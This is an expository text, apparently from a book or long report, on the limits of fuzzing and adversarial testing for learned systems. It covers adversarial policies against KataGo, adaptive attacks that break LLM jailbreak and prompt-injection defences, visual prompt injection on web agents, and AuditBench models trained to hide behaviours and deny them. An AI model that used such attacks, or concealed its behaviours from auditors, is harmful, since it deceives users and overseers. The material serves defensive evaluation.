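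The developer could also cluster whole episodes by what the component did, for example by grouping pricing-agent episodes with similar sequences of quotes and holdings. This is closer to what the trading firm cares about, but the estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the episodes. The estimated discovery probability is 1 if every episode is its own class, because all 10 million are then singletons, and 0 if all episodes belong to one class. A developer who chooses the clustering rule after seeing the data can obtain almost any figure in between, so they should fix the rule before the campaign starts.

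Testers can classify the scenarios instead of the responses. They might use weather, road type and traffic density for a self-driving car, or volatility and the size of the counterparty's orders for the pricing agent. Experts can read such a list and notice, for example, that the campaign contains no volatile markets with few buyers. But if the features describe only the starting conditions, the counts measure what the generator covered and not how the agent responds, because they would be identical for any agent tested on the same inputs.

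A new exploit counts as new behaviour whichever classes the developer picks, so the residual risk cannot exceed the true discovery probability. But the estimate of that probability can be far too low. In ordinary software, many harmless pieces of code are about as hard to reach as the bugs, so the tester can infer from singletons among them (classes seen exactly once) that rare behaviour remains. With a few broad clusters, the exploit may be the only rare behaviour. Once every other cluster has been seen at least twice, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero, even though an exploit with a probability of 1 in 10 million per episode has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10 million independent episodes.

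Lee and Böhme's accuracy figures come from software libraries and do not apply to classes devised for a pricing agent. The developer could repeat their check by using the first 5 million episodes to predict how many of the next 5 million will show a new class. A good prediction would support the estimate for those classes under that generator. It would not show whether new classes are related to exploits, which developers can examine by planting known faults.

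### The FFmpeg flaw

Even in ordinary software, a line of code can run many times without receiving the values that make it fail. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its language model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used library for encoding and decoding video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. That count is Anthropic's own, but the flaw itself has better support, since FFmpeg thanked the company for working patches (PiunikaWeb, 2026).

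Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain the flaw in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Each H.264 video frame consists of one or more slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The table's entries are 16-bit numbers, and FFmpeg initially sets them all to 65,535 to mean that no slice owns the block yet. The slice counter can go higher than that, so if an attacker builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them receives the number 65,535. The decoder then treats a nonexistent neighbouring block as part of that slice, writes outside the memory it should use, and crashes.

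Real videos use only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that starts from them would run this code constantly but almost never construct the frame that breaks it. The tools lacked the right input. A better oracle would not have helped, because a crash is easy to detect. Coverage records could not reveal the gap, because the line was among the most thoroughly covered in the sample. An empty class for "slice number reaches 65,535" would have revealed it, but a tester would have had to think of that condition first.

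Even if the five million executions were independent trials, they would bound the failure rate at 6 in 10 million only for inputs like those the tools generated. An attacker with one crafted file could trigger the crash every time. Carlini and colleagues do not consider this flaw critical and think it would be hard to use for anything beyond a crash. They found it with a model that reads the source code, proposes where a flaw might be, and runs the program to check, instead of mutating inputs at random. Several hundred such runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and also uncovered several other important vulnerabilities.

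### The cost of further discoveries

When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the remaining ones may need more computing power than it has. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how bug discovery scales with the number of machines, using more than four CPU-years of campaigns on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But each additional bug found in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor. They simulated the extra machines by compressing the timings of recorded campaigns and assumed that machines could share discoveries instantly and without overhead, so real campaigns would need more machines than they estimated.

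In the probability model behind this result, kind i appears in a trial with probability pᵢ, so the expected number of kinds found in n independent trials is the sum of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n over all kinds. A kind is likely to have appeared once n exceeds about 1/pᵢ. If about as many kinds have probabilities near 1 in 100 million as near 1 in 10 million, each tenfold increase in trials finds about the same number of new kinds. Lee and Böhme's FreeType campaign fits this pattern. Doubling the number of trials produced between 47 and 68 trials that reached new code, whether the campaign had run for a minute or a day.

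Böhme and Falk describe a hypothetical case in which Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines for a month and finds nothing new. It then uses 100 times as many machines, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more. This gives a well-funded developer some protection against attackers who use the same tool. Extrapolating from a flat discovery curve is still risky. When Böhme and Falk ran one fuzzer on the XML library libxml2 for three months, discovery sped up partway through and then continued along a steeper line.

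The law also applies only while the fuzzer stays the same. A different tool produces inputs with different probabilities, so it may easily reach a bug that the old tool would almost never reach. Carlini and colleagues ran Anthropic's models on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. One of the models, Mythos Preview, produced 595 crashes in the two lowest of five severity tiers and took full control of program execution in ten fully patched targets. Anthropic counted these results itself and compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, not with a fresh run of conventional fuzzers. Even so, the ten takeovers are good evidence that serious flaws can survive years of fuzzing.

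For the pricing agent, another 10 million episodes from the same unguided fuzzer would probably include about 40 that show behaviour missing from the first 10 million, if each singleton came from a different episode. The trading firm would probably learn more by spending the same budget on a generator built by someone else on different principles.

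## Why random volume does not bound a searching attacker

The bounds and estimates so far assume that inputs in deployment resemble those the developer's fuzzer produced. The trading firm's counterparties will choose their own moves, so some situations will be more common in the real market than in the fuzzing campaign. The developer's figures apply to the real market only if there is a limit to how much more common those situations can be.

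### Carrying a bound over to deployment

Let P(x) be the probability that the fuzzer produces input x, and Q(x) the probability that x occurs in deployment. Suppose no input is more than M times likelier in deployment than in the test:

Q(x) ≤ M × P(x) for every x

Adding up both sides over all the inputs that cause a failure gives

failure rate in deployment ≤ M × failure rate in the test

If the pricing agent's 10 million episodes were independent, the upper bound on its exploit rate was 3 in 10 million. With M = 10, the bound in deployment is 3 in a million, or three exploits a day instead of 0.3. An M of 10 could describe a market where crashes are ten times as common as in the simulator but otherwise look the same. M has to hold for every input that might fail, so neglecting one kind of input can invalidate the bound. If real traders sometimes place larger orders than the fuzzer can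 generate, P(x) is zero for those orders and no finite M exists.

Suppose that exploits have total probability p under the fuzzer, and that a counterparty plays only exploits. The failure rate against this counterparty is 1, so M must be at least 1/p. The bound M × p is then at least 1, which is useless because no failure rate can exceed 1. The clean record of 10 million episodes implies that p is at most 3 in 10 million, so M is at least 3.3 million. More testing does not help, because a clean record a hundred times as long would lower the ceiling on p by a factor of 100 and raise the minimum M by the same factor.

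Such counterparties could be rare and still cause most of the firm's losses. If one episode in a thousand involves someone who knows an exploit and uses it, the firm suffers about 1,000 exploits a day.

### What feedback is worth

An adaptive attack searches for failures by using the component's responses, or knowledge of its defence, to choose the next input. It can find exploits that random testing would almost never produce.

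Suppose an exploit consists of 12 particular moves in a row, the counterparty has ten options at each move, and the fuzzer picks among them at random. The probability of the exploit is then 10^-12 per episode. A campaign of 10 million episodes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the developer would need 3 trillion episodes, which would take about 820 years at 10 million a day.

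Suppose also that each correct move slightly raises the counterparty's average gain. A trader can then find the moves one at a time by trying all ten options for the first move, keeping the best, and going on to the next. Gains vary between episodes, so the trader might have to try each option 30 times to see which is best. The search would then take 10 options × 12 moves × 30 tries = 3,600 episodes, which the firm's agent would play in about five minutes.

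The search is short only because the trader can see partial success. If the gain stayed flat until all 12 moves were right, a trader with no other information would have to guess among a trillion sequences. Real components probably fall somewhere between these cases, and a random campaign that finds no failures doesn't show where. Estimates of undiscovered behaviour have the same weakness, because they also depend on the fuzzer's input probabilities.

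### Exploitability

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, use a standard measure from game theory for what a searching opponent could gain. The exploitability of a component π, in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, is

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v

Here σ is any strategy the opponent could use, u(σ, π) is the opponent's average gain from using σ against π, and v is the average gain if both sides played perfectly.

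Any attack gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best strategy does at least as well as the one tried. If perfect play would leave both sides even, and a tester finds a strategy that wins 40 units per episode on average, the pricing agent's exploitability is at least 40. If the best strategy a search finds wins only 2 units, exploitability is at least 2 and may still be 500. A failed search shows only that one method, with one budget and one kind of access, did not find a better strategy. Researchers can compute the best strategy exactly in some small games, but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions.

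Exploitability also includes small, repeated losses that the developer's oracle misses. A trader who reliably won 10 units per episode would never reach the oracle's threshold of 100. If that trader took part in a tenth of the firm's million daily episodes, the firm would lose a million units a day and the oracle would record no exploit.

### The attack on KataGo

In the best-documented case of a successful search against a heavily tested component, Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. It can also search ahead before each move, with the amount of search measured in "visits". Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is comparable to a top-100 European player with no search, and much stronger than the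 best humans with 4,096 visits per move.

The attack by Wang and colleagues uncovered weaknesses in KataGo, despite good reasons to expect the program to be hard to exploit. In self-play, the opponent always tries to win and improves along with the program. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Many Go players had also used KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited these weaknesses.

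In their method, victim-play, Wang and colleagues froze KataGo, the victim, and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker therefore needs a copy of the victim to query, but does not need to see its weights. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game against full-strength KataGo, so they started it against an early version. As its win rate rose, they moved to later versions, and then to versions with more search.

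The resulting adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary left a few stones in an area that KataGo controlled, KataGo passed as though it had already won, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a simple rule set for computer Go, the stray stones prevented KataGo from scoring the surrounding area.

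Some observers doubted that this was a real failure. Human players would normally agree that the stray stones were dead and remove them before counting, so KataGo may have passed because it was playing by human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play and configured it to use Tromp-Taylor scoring. They add that their version of these rules was at least as common in KataGo's training as any other. KataGo's developer put its share at a few percent, or as much as 10 to 20% ignoring minor differences. The reply shows that KataGo failed under the rules it was set to follow, but not that it would lose such games under human rules, so whether this counts as an exploit depends on which rules the oracle applies.

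This dispute does not apply to the next attack. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing no longer affected the result, and the original adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it wins by capturing stones. According to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring, and the adversary surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often does not detect the danger until one move before the capture.

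This cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 82% of games at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where a single move can take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%.

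Training the cyclic adversary took 14.0% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but it has learned to exploit one weakness in one kind of opponent.

Two other superhuman programs share that weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Humans have had much more success with the same idea. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat virtually anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

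Keeping a component's weights secret therefore does not necessarily protect it, because attackers can practise on a similar system. Traders who could not query the pricing agent freely might train an imitation of it and search the imitation for weaknesses.

### Three defences for KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won none of its 50 games against the retrained program at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

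Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence, which they call positional adversarial training, and developed two more. One was iterated adversarial training, in which they trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary to beat KataGo, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines small local patterns into larger ones, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They had to train this program from scratch, and they estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top humans.

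None of the defences stopped newly trained adversaries:

| Defended program | New attack | Attack's win rate | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91% | 512 |
| Positional training, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Positional training, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Iterated training, after nine rounds | Final adversary of the series, cyclic | 42% | 65,536 |
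| Iterated training, after nine rounds | "Atari" attack, cyclic | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The gift attack, which was new, induces KataGo to give up two stones needlessly in a position where the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The other attacks are variants of the same encirclement. A human who understands the encirclement can defend against all the variants about equally easily, but KataGo had to learn each one more or less separately.

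In each round of iterated training, KataGo still quickly learned to win more than 95% of games, at 256 visits, against the adversary it was training on. Defending against a known attack also took much less computing than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, the attacks used 18 times as much computing as the defences. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Wang and colleagues had also thought it plausible that much more adversarial training would make attacks on KataGo require too much computing to be practical. Nobody has yet shown this, and the gift attack used only 6% as much computing as the victim's training.

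It is less clear how far these results apply outside Go. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and all the programs in these experiments learned by self-play. Other training methods, including some that have produced strong poker and Stratego programs, may produce more robust programs. On the other hand, Go should favour the defender because the programs are far better than humans, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the defenders knew which attack to prepare for.

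### Success as a curve

The table above gives the defended program's search budget because the win rates mean little without it. The atari attack won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The attacker's budget matters just as much, so testers should plot the success rate against the attacker's compute, with a separate curve for each setting of the defence.

Tseng and colleagues' curves show why a single win rate can mislead. After 500 V100 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of games against the iteratively trained KataGo at 256 visits. The original cyclic adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended KataGo, so a comparison at 500 GPU-days and 256 visits would probably have ranked the defended program as weaker. At 4,096 visits the ranking reverses. The atari adversary stopped improving after about 1,400 GPU-days, with a win rate of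 4%, while the original adversary learned to beat the undefended program almost every time.

A curve also shows whether success was still rising when the budget ran out. If it was, the final figure mainly reflects the size of the budget. Finally, a buyer can compare the cost of an attack with what the attacker would win. For the pricing agent, an exploit that costs 50,000 units to find and wins 100 units each time pays for itself after 500 uses, so the firm would need to notice it and stop trading before then.

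### Defences for language models

Researchers have often tested language model defences against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some target jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content its developers have forbidden. Others target prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page so that a model reading it acts against its user's wishes.

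The researchers used four kinds of attack. Gradient-based attacks used the model's internal calculations to find helpful changes to the wording. In the reinforcement-learning attacks, a second language model proposed wordings and learned from their scores. The search-based attacks kept the most successful wordings and used a language model to produce variations on them. The fourth kind came from more than 500 people in an online competition. The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence, and checked the successes by hand to make sure they hadn't just fooled the scoring system.

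Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One of them, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to ignore injected instructions. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for models that use tools such as email and calendars, succeeded against it 2% of the time. The search-based attack raised that rate to 96%. For two defences that add instructions to the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%. Of four filters that try to detect malicious text, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks and the best let through 71%.

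Knowing how the defence worked helped the search but was not always essential. MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time with a different task and compares the model's actions in the two runs, failed against 76% of attacks when the search had no information about MELON and 95% when it had a full description.

Automated search did not find everything either. On a selected subset of scenarios, it succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. If the developers had relied on the automated search alone, they would have recorded almost a third of those scenarios as safe.

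These results refute the defences' claims of near-zero attack success, but they cannot be used to rank the defences, because each was tested on its own benchmark with its own attack. They also show little about the resources an attack needs. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample resources to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of GPUs can overcome it in a day. That is the right standard for a system that many capable people want to break, but a firm that faces only casual attackers might reasonably accept a weaker one. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

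In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on agents that operate websites for a user. They built 360 pages with harmless-looking pop-ups whose buttons led to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a file download. Half the pages were for agents that see only screenshots, and the rest were for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. A language model then rewrote each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using a description of the defence and its feedback from earlier rounds. The researchers ran each final page three more times and counted how often the agent completed the harmful step.

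After the search, the average attack success rate was 91.87% across ten defences for the screenshot agents and 91.99% across eleven for the others. However, most of these defences had already failed on the original pages, where the averages were about 78% and 81%. The effect of adaptation is clearest for the few defences that had seemed to work. With SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious visual patterns, the success rate against the second group of agents rose from 15.9% on the original pages to 80.6% after the search. The search had only ten rounds, and Zhang and colleagues state that their rates are not upper bounds.

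Zhang and colleagues' study also shows how much results can depend on the choice of fixed test. A detector called WARD-2B had cut the success rate of attacks on screenshot agents from 82.7% to zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose. On the study's own fixed pages, attacks succeeded 91.5% of the time despite the detector, without any search. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector on their pages, it stopped every attack but also raised false alarms on similar harmless pop-ups, 38.9% of them for the screenshot agents and 76.7% for the other agents. Because the retraining used the same kind of attack page as the test, the detector may not do as well against a fresh search.

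### Upper bounds by proof

Testers need a proof to bound what every possible attacker can gain. For example, researchers have measured the same weakness in learned auctions both by attacking the auctions and by proving a limit on it.

In many auctions, bidders can gain by bidding something other than what they think the items are worth. An auction is strategyproof if this never pays. RegretNet is a neural network that takes everyone's bids and decides who gets which items and what they pay. Its training rewards revenue and penalises regret, which is the most a bidder could gain by bidding dishonestly:

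regret = utility from the best possible bid − utility from an honest bid

Researchers usually measure regret with gradient ascent, which starts from an honest bid and repeatedly adjusts it to increase the bidder's utility. This attack gives only a lower bound on regret, because it may stop at a bid that no small adjustment improves even though a very different bid would be better.

Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) also computed an upper bound in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*. They modified RegretNet so that every part of it could be represented exactly in an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of the network's units output the larger of zero and their input. A 0-or-1 variable records which case applies, and the remaining relationships are mostly linear. A solver can then find the best dishonest bid, or at least prove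 that no bid gains more than a certain amount.

For two bidders and two items, each with a value between 0 and 1, one version of the network had an average measured regret of 0.009 and an average certified regret of 0.014, about 1.6% of the seller's average revenue. Across the experiments, gradient ascent found between 53% and 84% of the certified regret, even with 1,000 steps. The gap could be much larger in other systems. Before the attacks on KataGo, the known lower bound on its exploitability was far below what the cyclic adversary later achieved.

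Each of these certificates applies to one set of true valuations and honest bids from the other bidders, so Curry and colleagues still had to average over a random sample of valuations. Sampling is sensible here because the attacker chooses the dishonest bid, which the proof covers, but not how much everyone values the items. The average may still be wrong if real valuations differ from the sampled ones.

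Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, go further for single-item auctions and prove strategyproofness for all possible bids. They rely on Roger Myerson's theorem that a payment rule can make honest bidding optimal if a winner who raises their bid always remains the winner. Their solver searches the whole network for a violation of this condition. If it finds one, they use the bids involved to retrain the network, or correct the allocation afterwards by raising the price that the winner must meet.

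The proof costs little revenue in their tests. In the main comparison, their auctions earned on average 0.26% less than a theoretical ceiling, while the best competing method earned 2.7% less. But the guarantee covers only a bidder acting alone, so it does not rule out collusion.

Size is the main obstacle to such proofs. Every unit that might be in either of its two states can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 such units could have 2^100 cases. Solvers can rule out most cases without examining them, but solving time still grows quickly. Curry and colleagues trained their networks so that more units stayed in one state for all permitted inputs. For two bidders and two items, this cut the average time per certificate from 13.9 to 5.8 seconds. Their largest auctions had three bidders and three items. Six years later, Guo and colleagues still call the networks they can verify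 exactly "tiny".

Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works with much larger networks, because it only requires running them. Instead of classifying an input once, the smoothed system adds random noise to many copies of it, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, and the most common answer has probability p greater than one half, that answer cannot change for any alteration of the input smaller than

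radius = s × Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The guarantee works because a small alteration to the input changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. This is the same change-of-distribution argument as before, except that the tester deliberately adds noise to keep an attacker from shifting the probabilities very far. The tester must still estimate p by sampling. If all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same answer, the rule of three gives a lower bound on p of 0.99997, and with s = 0.5 the certified radius is 2.0. Using 10 million copies would increase the radius only to 2.5.

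A radius of 2.0 is small for a large image. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows each number to change by about 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. More noise gives a larger radius but usually makes the classifier less accurate. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed system, which needs many runs for each decision. It does not cover attackers who are free to make large changes. The Go attacks used ordinary legal moves, and an injected instruction can replace a whole paragraph.

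The pricing agent's counterparties can similarly choose any permitted sequence of trades, so smoothing would help little. A proof about the agent's network would have to cover every such sequence. It would be easier to prove that a hand-written loss limit, like the one used earlier as prior evidence, always closes trades in time, provided the agent can trade at the price the limit assumes. Such a proof would rule out every exploit as the oracle defines it, but a trader could still repeatedly win 99 units per episode.

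## Checking that the test could have found an exploit

Nobody can yet prove much about a large learned component, so buyers mostly rely on searches that found nothing. Such a search is good evidence only if it would probably have caught an exploit had there been one. Testers can measure this by running the search on cases where they already know whether an exploit exists.

### Planted weaknesses

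The most direct check is to run the same campaign on copies of the component with planted weaknesses, or on an old version with known exploits. Kaur calls these positive controls and argues that nobody can weigh a null result without knowing how often the campaign succeeds on them. According to Kaur, laboratories often build positive controls, but almost none publish the success rate.

Suppose the developer makes 20 copies of the pricing agent, plants a different weakness in each, and the campaign detects 14 of them. The estimated detection rate is 70%, but 20 is a small sample, so the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is only 49%. Even if the campaign had detected all 20, the lower bound would be 86%.

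The effect on the developer's failure-rate bound depends on why the campaign missed the other six. If the fuzzer never produced the trades that trigger them, the rule of three still holds, because it already allows for exploits that the fuzzer produces too rarely to see. The bound is too low if the fuzzer did produce those trades and the harness recorded a pass, perhaps because the counterparty's profit arrived in a settlement after the episode ended. If exploits occur at rate p and the harness records a share d of them, it records exploits at rate d × p, so the bound becomes

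p ≤ 3/(n × d)

With d = 0.49, the bound roughly doubles, from 3.0 to 6.1 in 10 million. The bounds on recorded exploits and on d may each be wrong 5% of the time, so the developer can claim only 90% confidence that both hold. Computing each at 97.5% confidence would restore the overall confidence to 95%, but the bound would rise to 8.1 in 10 million.

The misses weaken the evidence that the agent has no exploit, whatever their cause. If a campaign detects 70% of weaknesses like the planted ones and always comes back clean for a sound agent, a clean run multiplies by 0.3 the odds that the agent has such a weakness. Someone who thought a weakness was 50% likely before the run should now think it is 23% likely, or 34% likely if the detection rate is really 49%.

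False alarms on safe models further reduce the value of a clean run. In Kaur's example, a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of nine when it finds nothing. If it instead flags 85% of safe models, the factor is only 1.5.

### How planted faults differ from real ones

These figures hold only if the campaign finds real exploits about as often as planted ones. In ordinary software, that assumption can be badly wrong. Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, ran eight fuzzers on 20 test programs for more than 83 CPU-years. In the 16 programs that came from a bug-finding competition, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 injected bugs (85%) but none of the 50 known real bugs.

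Bundt and colleagues think the difference comes from where the bugs are. The main injection tool runs a program on a sample input and places bugs along the path the input takes, so they end up in code that fuzzers routinely reach. The real bugs were in code that fuzzers reach less often.

Mutation analysis avoids this bias by making small changes throughout the code. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) made 141,278 such changes to seven programs, for example by replacing "less than" with "at least". The best of four fuzzers executed the code at 30.9% of the changes but detected only 8.8% of all changes, so it missed more than 70% of those it reached. Most of the undetected changes would still have altered the program's behaviour, but a fuzzer that recognises only crashes and hangs cannot detect this. A more sensitive detector of memory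 errors raised the detection rate only to 9.1%.

Some of these misses do not reflect a weakness in the fuzzer, because earlier studies found that 10% to 23% of such changes may not affect behaviour. Görz and colleagues linked 71 of 100 recent vulnerabilities to these changes, which is some evidence that the changes resemble real faults.

Faults in learned components often come from training, so Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *μPRL*, model their planted faults on real mistakes collected from the code repositories of reinforcement-learning projects. Testers may also need to change the environment to see such faults, because some of the faults in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) showed up only when the agents ran in environments different from the ones they had trained in.

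With language models, the detection rate can depend heavily on how the testers planted the weakness. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and to avoid admitting it. A language-model investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool. With that tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool gave almost no advantage on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. A developer could therefore raise the reported detection rate by planting weaknesses in a way that makes them easier to find.

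Testers should also confirm that the weakness is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models by a rule fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an unaltered model. Only seven passed. If testers count an absent weakness as a miss, they will underestimate the detection rate.

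Naturally occurring flaws avoid most of these problems. In *MobileCybench* (2026), AI agents searched mobile apps for 24 known vulnerabilities, none of them inserted for the benchmark. At least one configuration found 19 of them, or 79%. That score is better evidence than the same score on injected bugs, but it is probably still too optimistic, because the list contains only flaws that somebody had already found.

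### Oracle errors

The corrected bound for the pricing agent allows for failures that the harness misses but not for false alarms. Many oracles make both errors, especially language models that judge the output of other models. Let θ be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge flags, and f the share of passes that it flags by mistake. The observed rate r is then

r = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

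and solving for θ gives

θ = (r − f)/(s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, with s and f estimated from a human-labelled sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to divide the labelling between failures and passes that shortens the interval.

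When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier that decides whether points from two reviews of a scientific paper are similar. It caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs. If a judge with the same error rates scored a chatbot that fails 1% of the time, it would flag 4.0% of the responses, and nearly four in five flags would be false alarms.

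The formula would recover the true 1% if the testers knew s and f exactly. But 3 errors in 94 are consistent with a false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%, so the 4.0% might all be false alarms. If r is below the estimate of f, the formula gives a negative failure rate, which the paper on AI reviewers replaces with zero.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had this problem with a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the human-labelled sample had only three titles from outside it, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The judge's overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points because its 8 false positives partly cancelled out its 16 false negatives, which might not happen in a catalogue with a different mix of titles. The labelling form also showed labellers the judge's verdict, which may have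 influenced their answers, and the sample was too small to rule this out.

The correction is also unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because s − f is then close to zero and small errors in s or f cause large errors in θ. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) considers an alternative called PPI++, which does not divide by s − f. PPI++ takes the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and adds the difference between the judge's flag rate on the test trials and on the labelled ones, multiplied by a weight that keeps the variance low. But it needs labelled responses from every model under test. With the original correction, testers can reuse s and f for a new model if the judge is equally accurate on it, though a new model may fail in ways that are new to the judge.

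A campaign with no flags has no false alarms to correct for, but the oracle may have missed failures, so the bound on the failure rate has to be divided by s, the share of real failures the oracle flags. Testers can't estimate s by rechecking flagged trials, because there are none, and if missed failures are rare, a random sample of passes will contain hardly any. They need to test the oracle on a set of known failures, either planted or collected elsewhere.

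### Gradient masking and weak attacks

A guided search can fail because the defence hides the signal that guides the search. Many attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel affects the classifier's error. The attack changes the image slightly in the most harmful direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Under gradient masking, the defence makes the gradient zero, noisy or misleading, but the harmful images still exist. The pricing agent might hide the signal in a similar way if it rounded its quotes to whole units. The quotes would not respond to a search that made tiny changes to its orders, but a trader who tried bigger changes could still find an exploit.

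Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned the known problems with gradient attacks, and two new ones, into six automatic warnings:

- The gradient is zero, or the program cannot compute it.
- The loss that the attack tries to reduce varies erratically between almost identical inputs.
- The attack found a harmful input along the way but returned a harmless one.
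- The attack was still making progress when it stopped.
- The input fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on how far it can change the input.

The bug that throws away harmful inputs was present in the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks. Pintor and colleagues then repaired the attacks on seven published defences and tested each defence on 100 images. The defended models classified between 32% and 95% of the images correctly under the original attacks, but only between 0% and 9% under the repaired ones.

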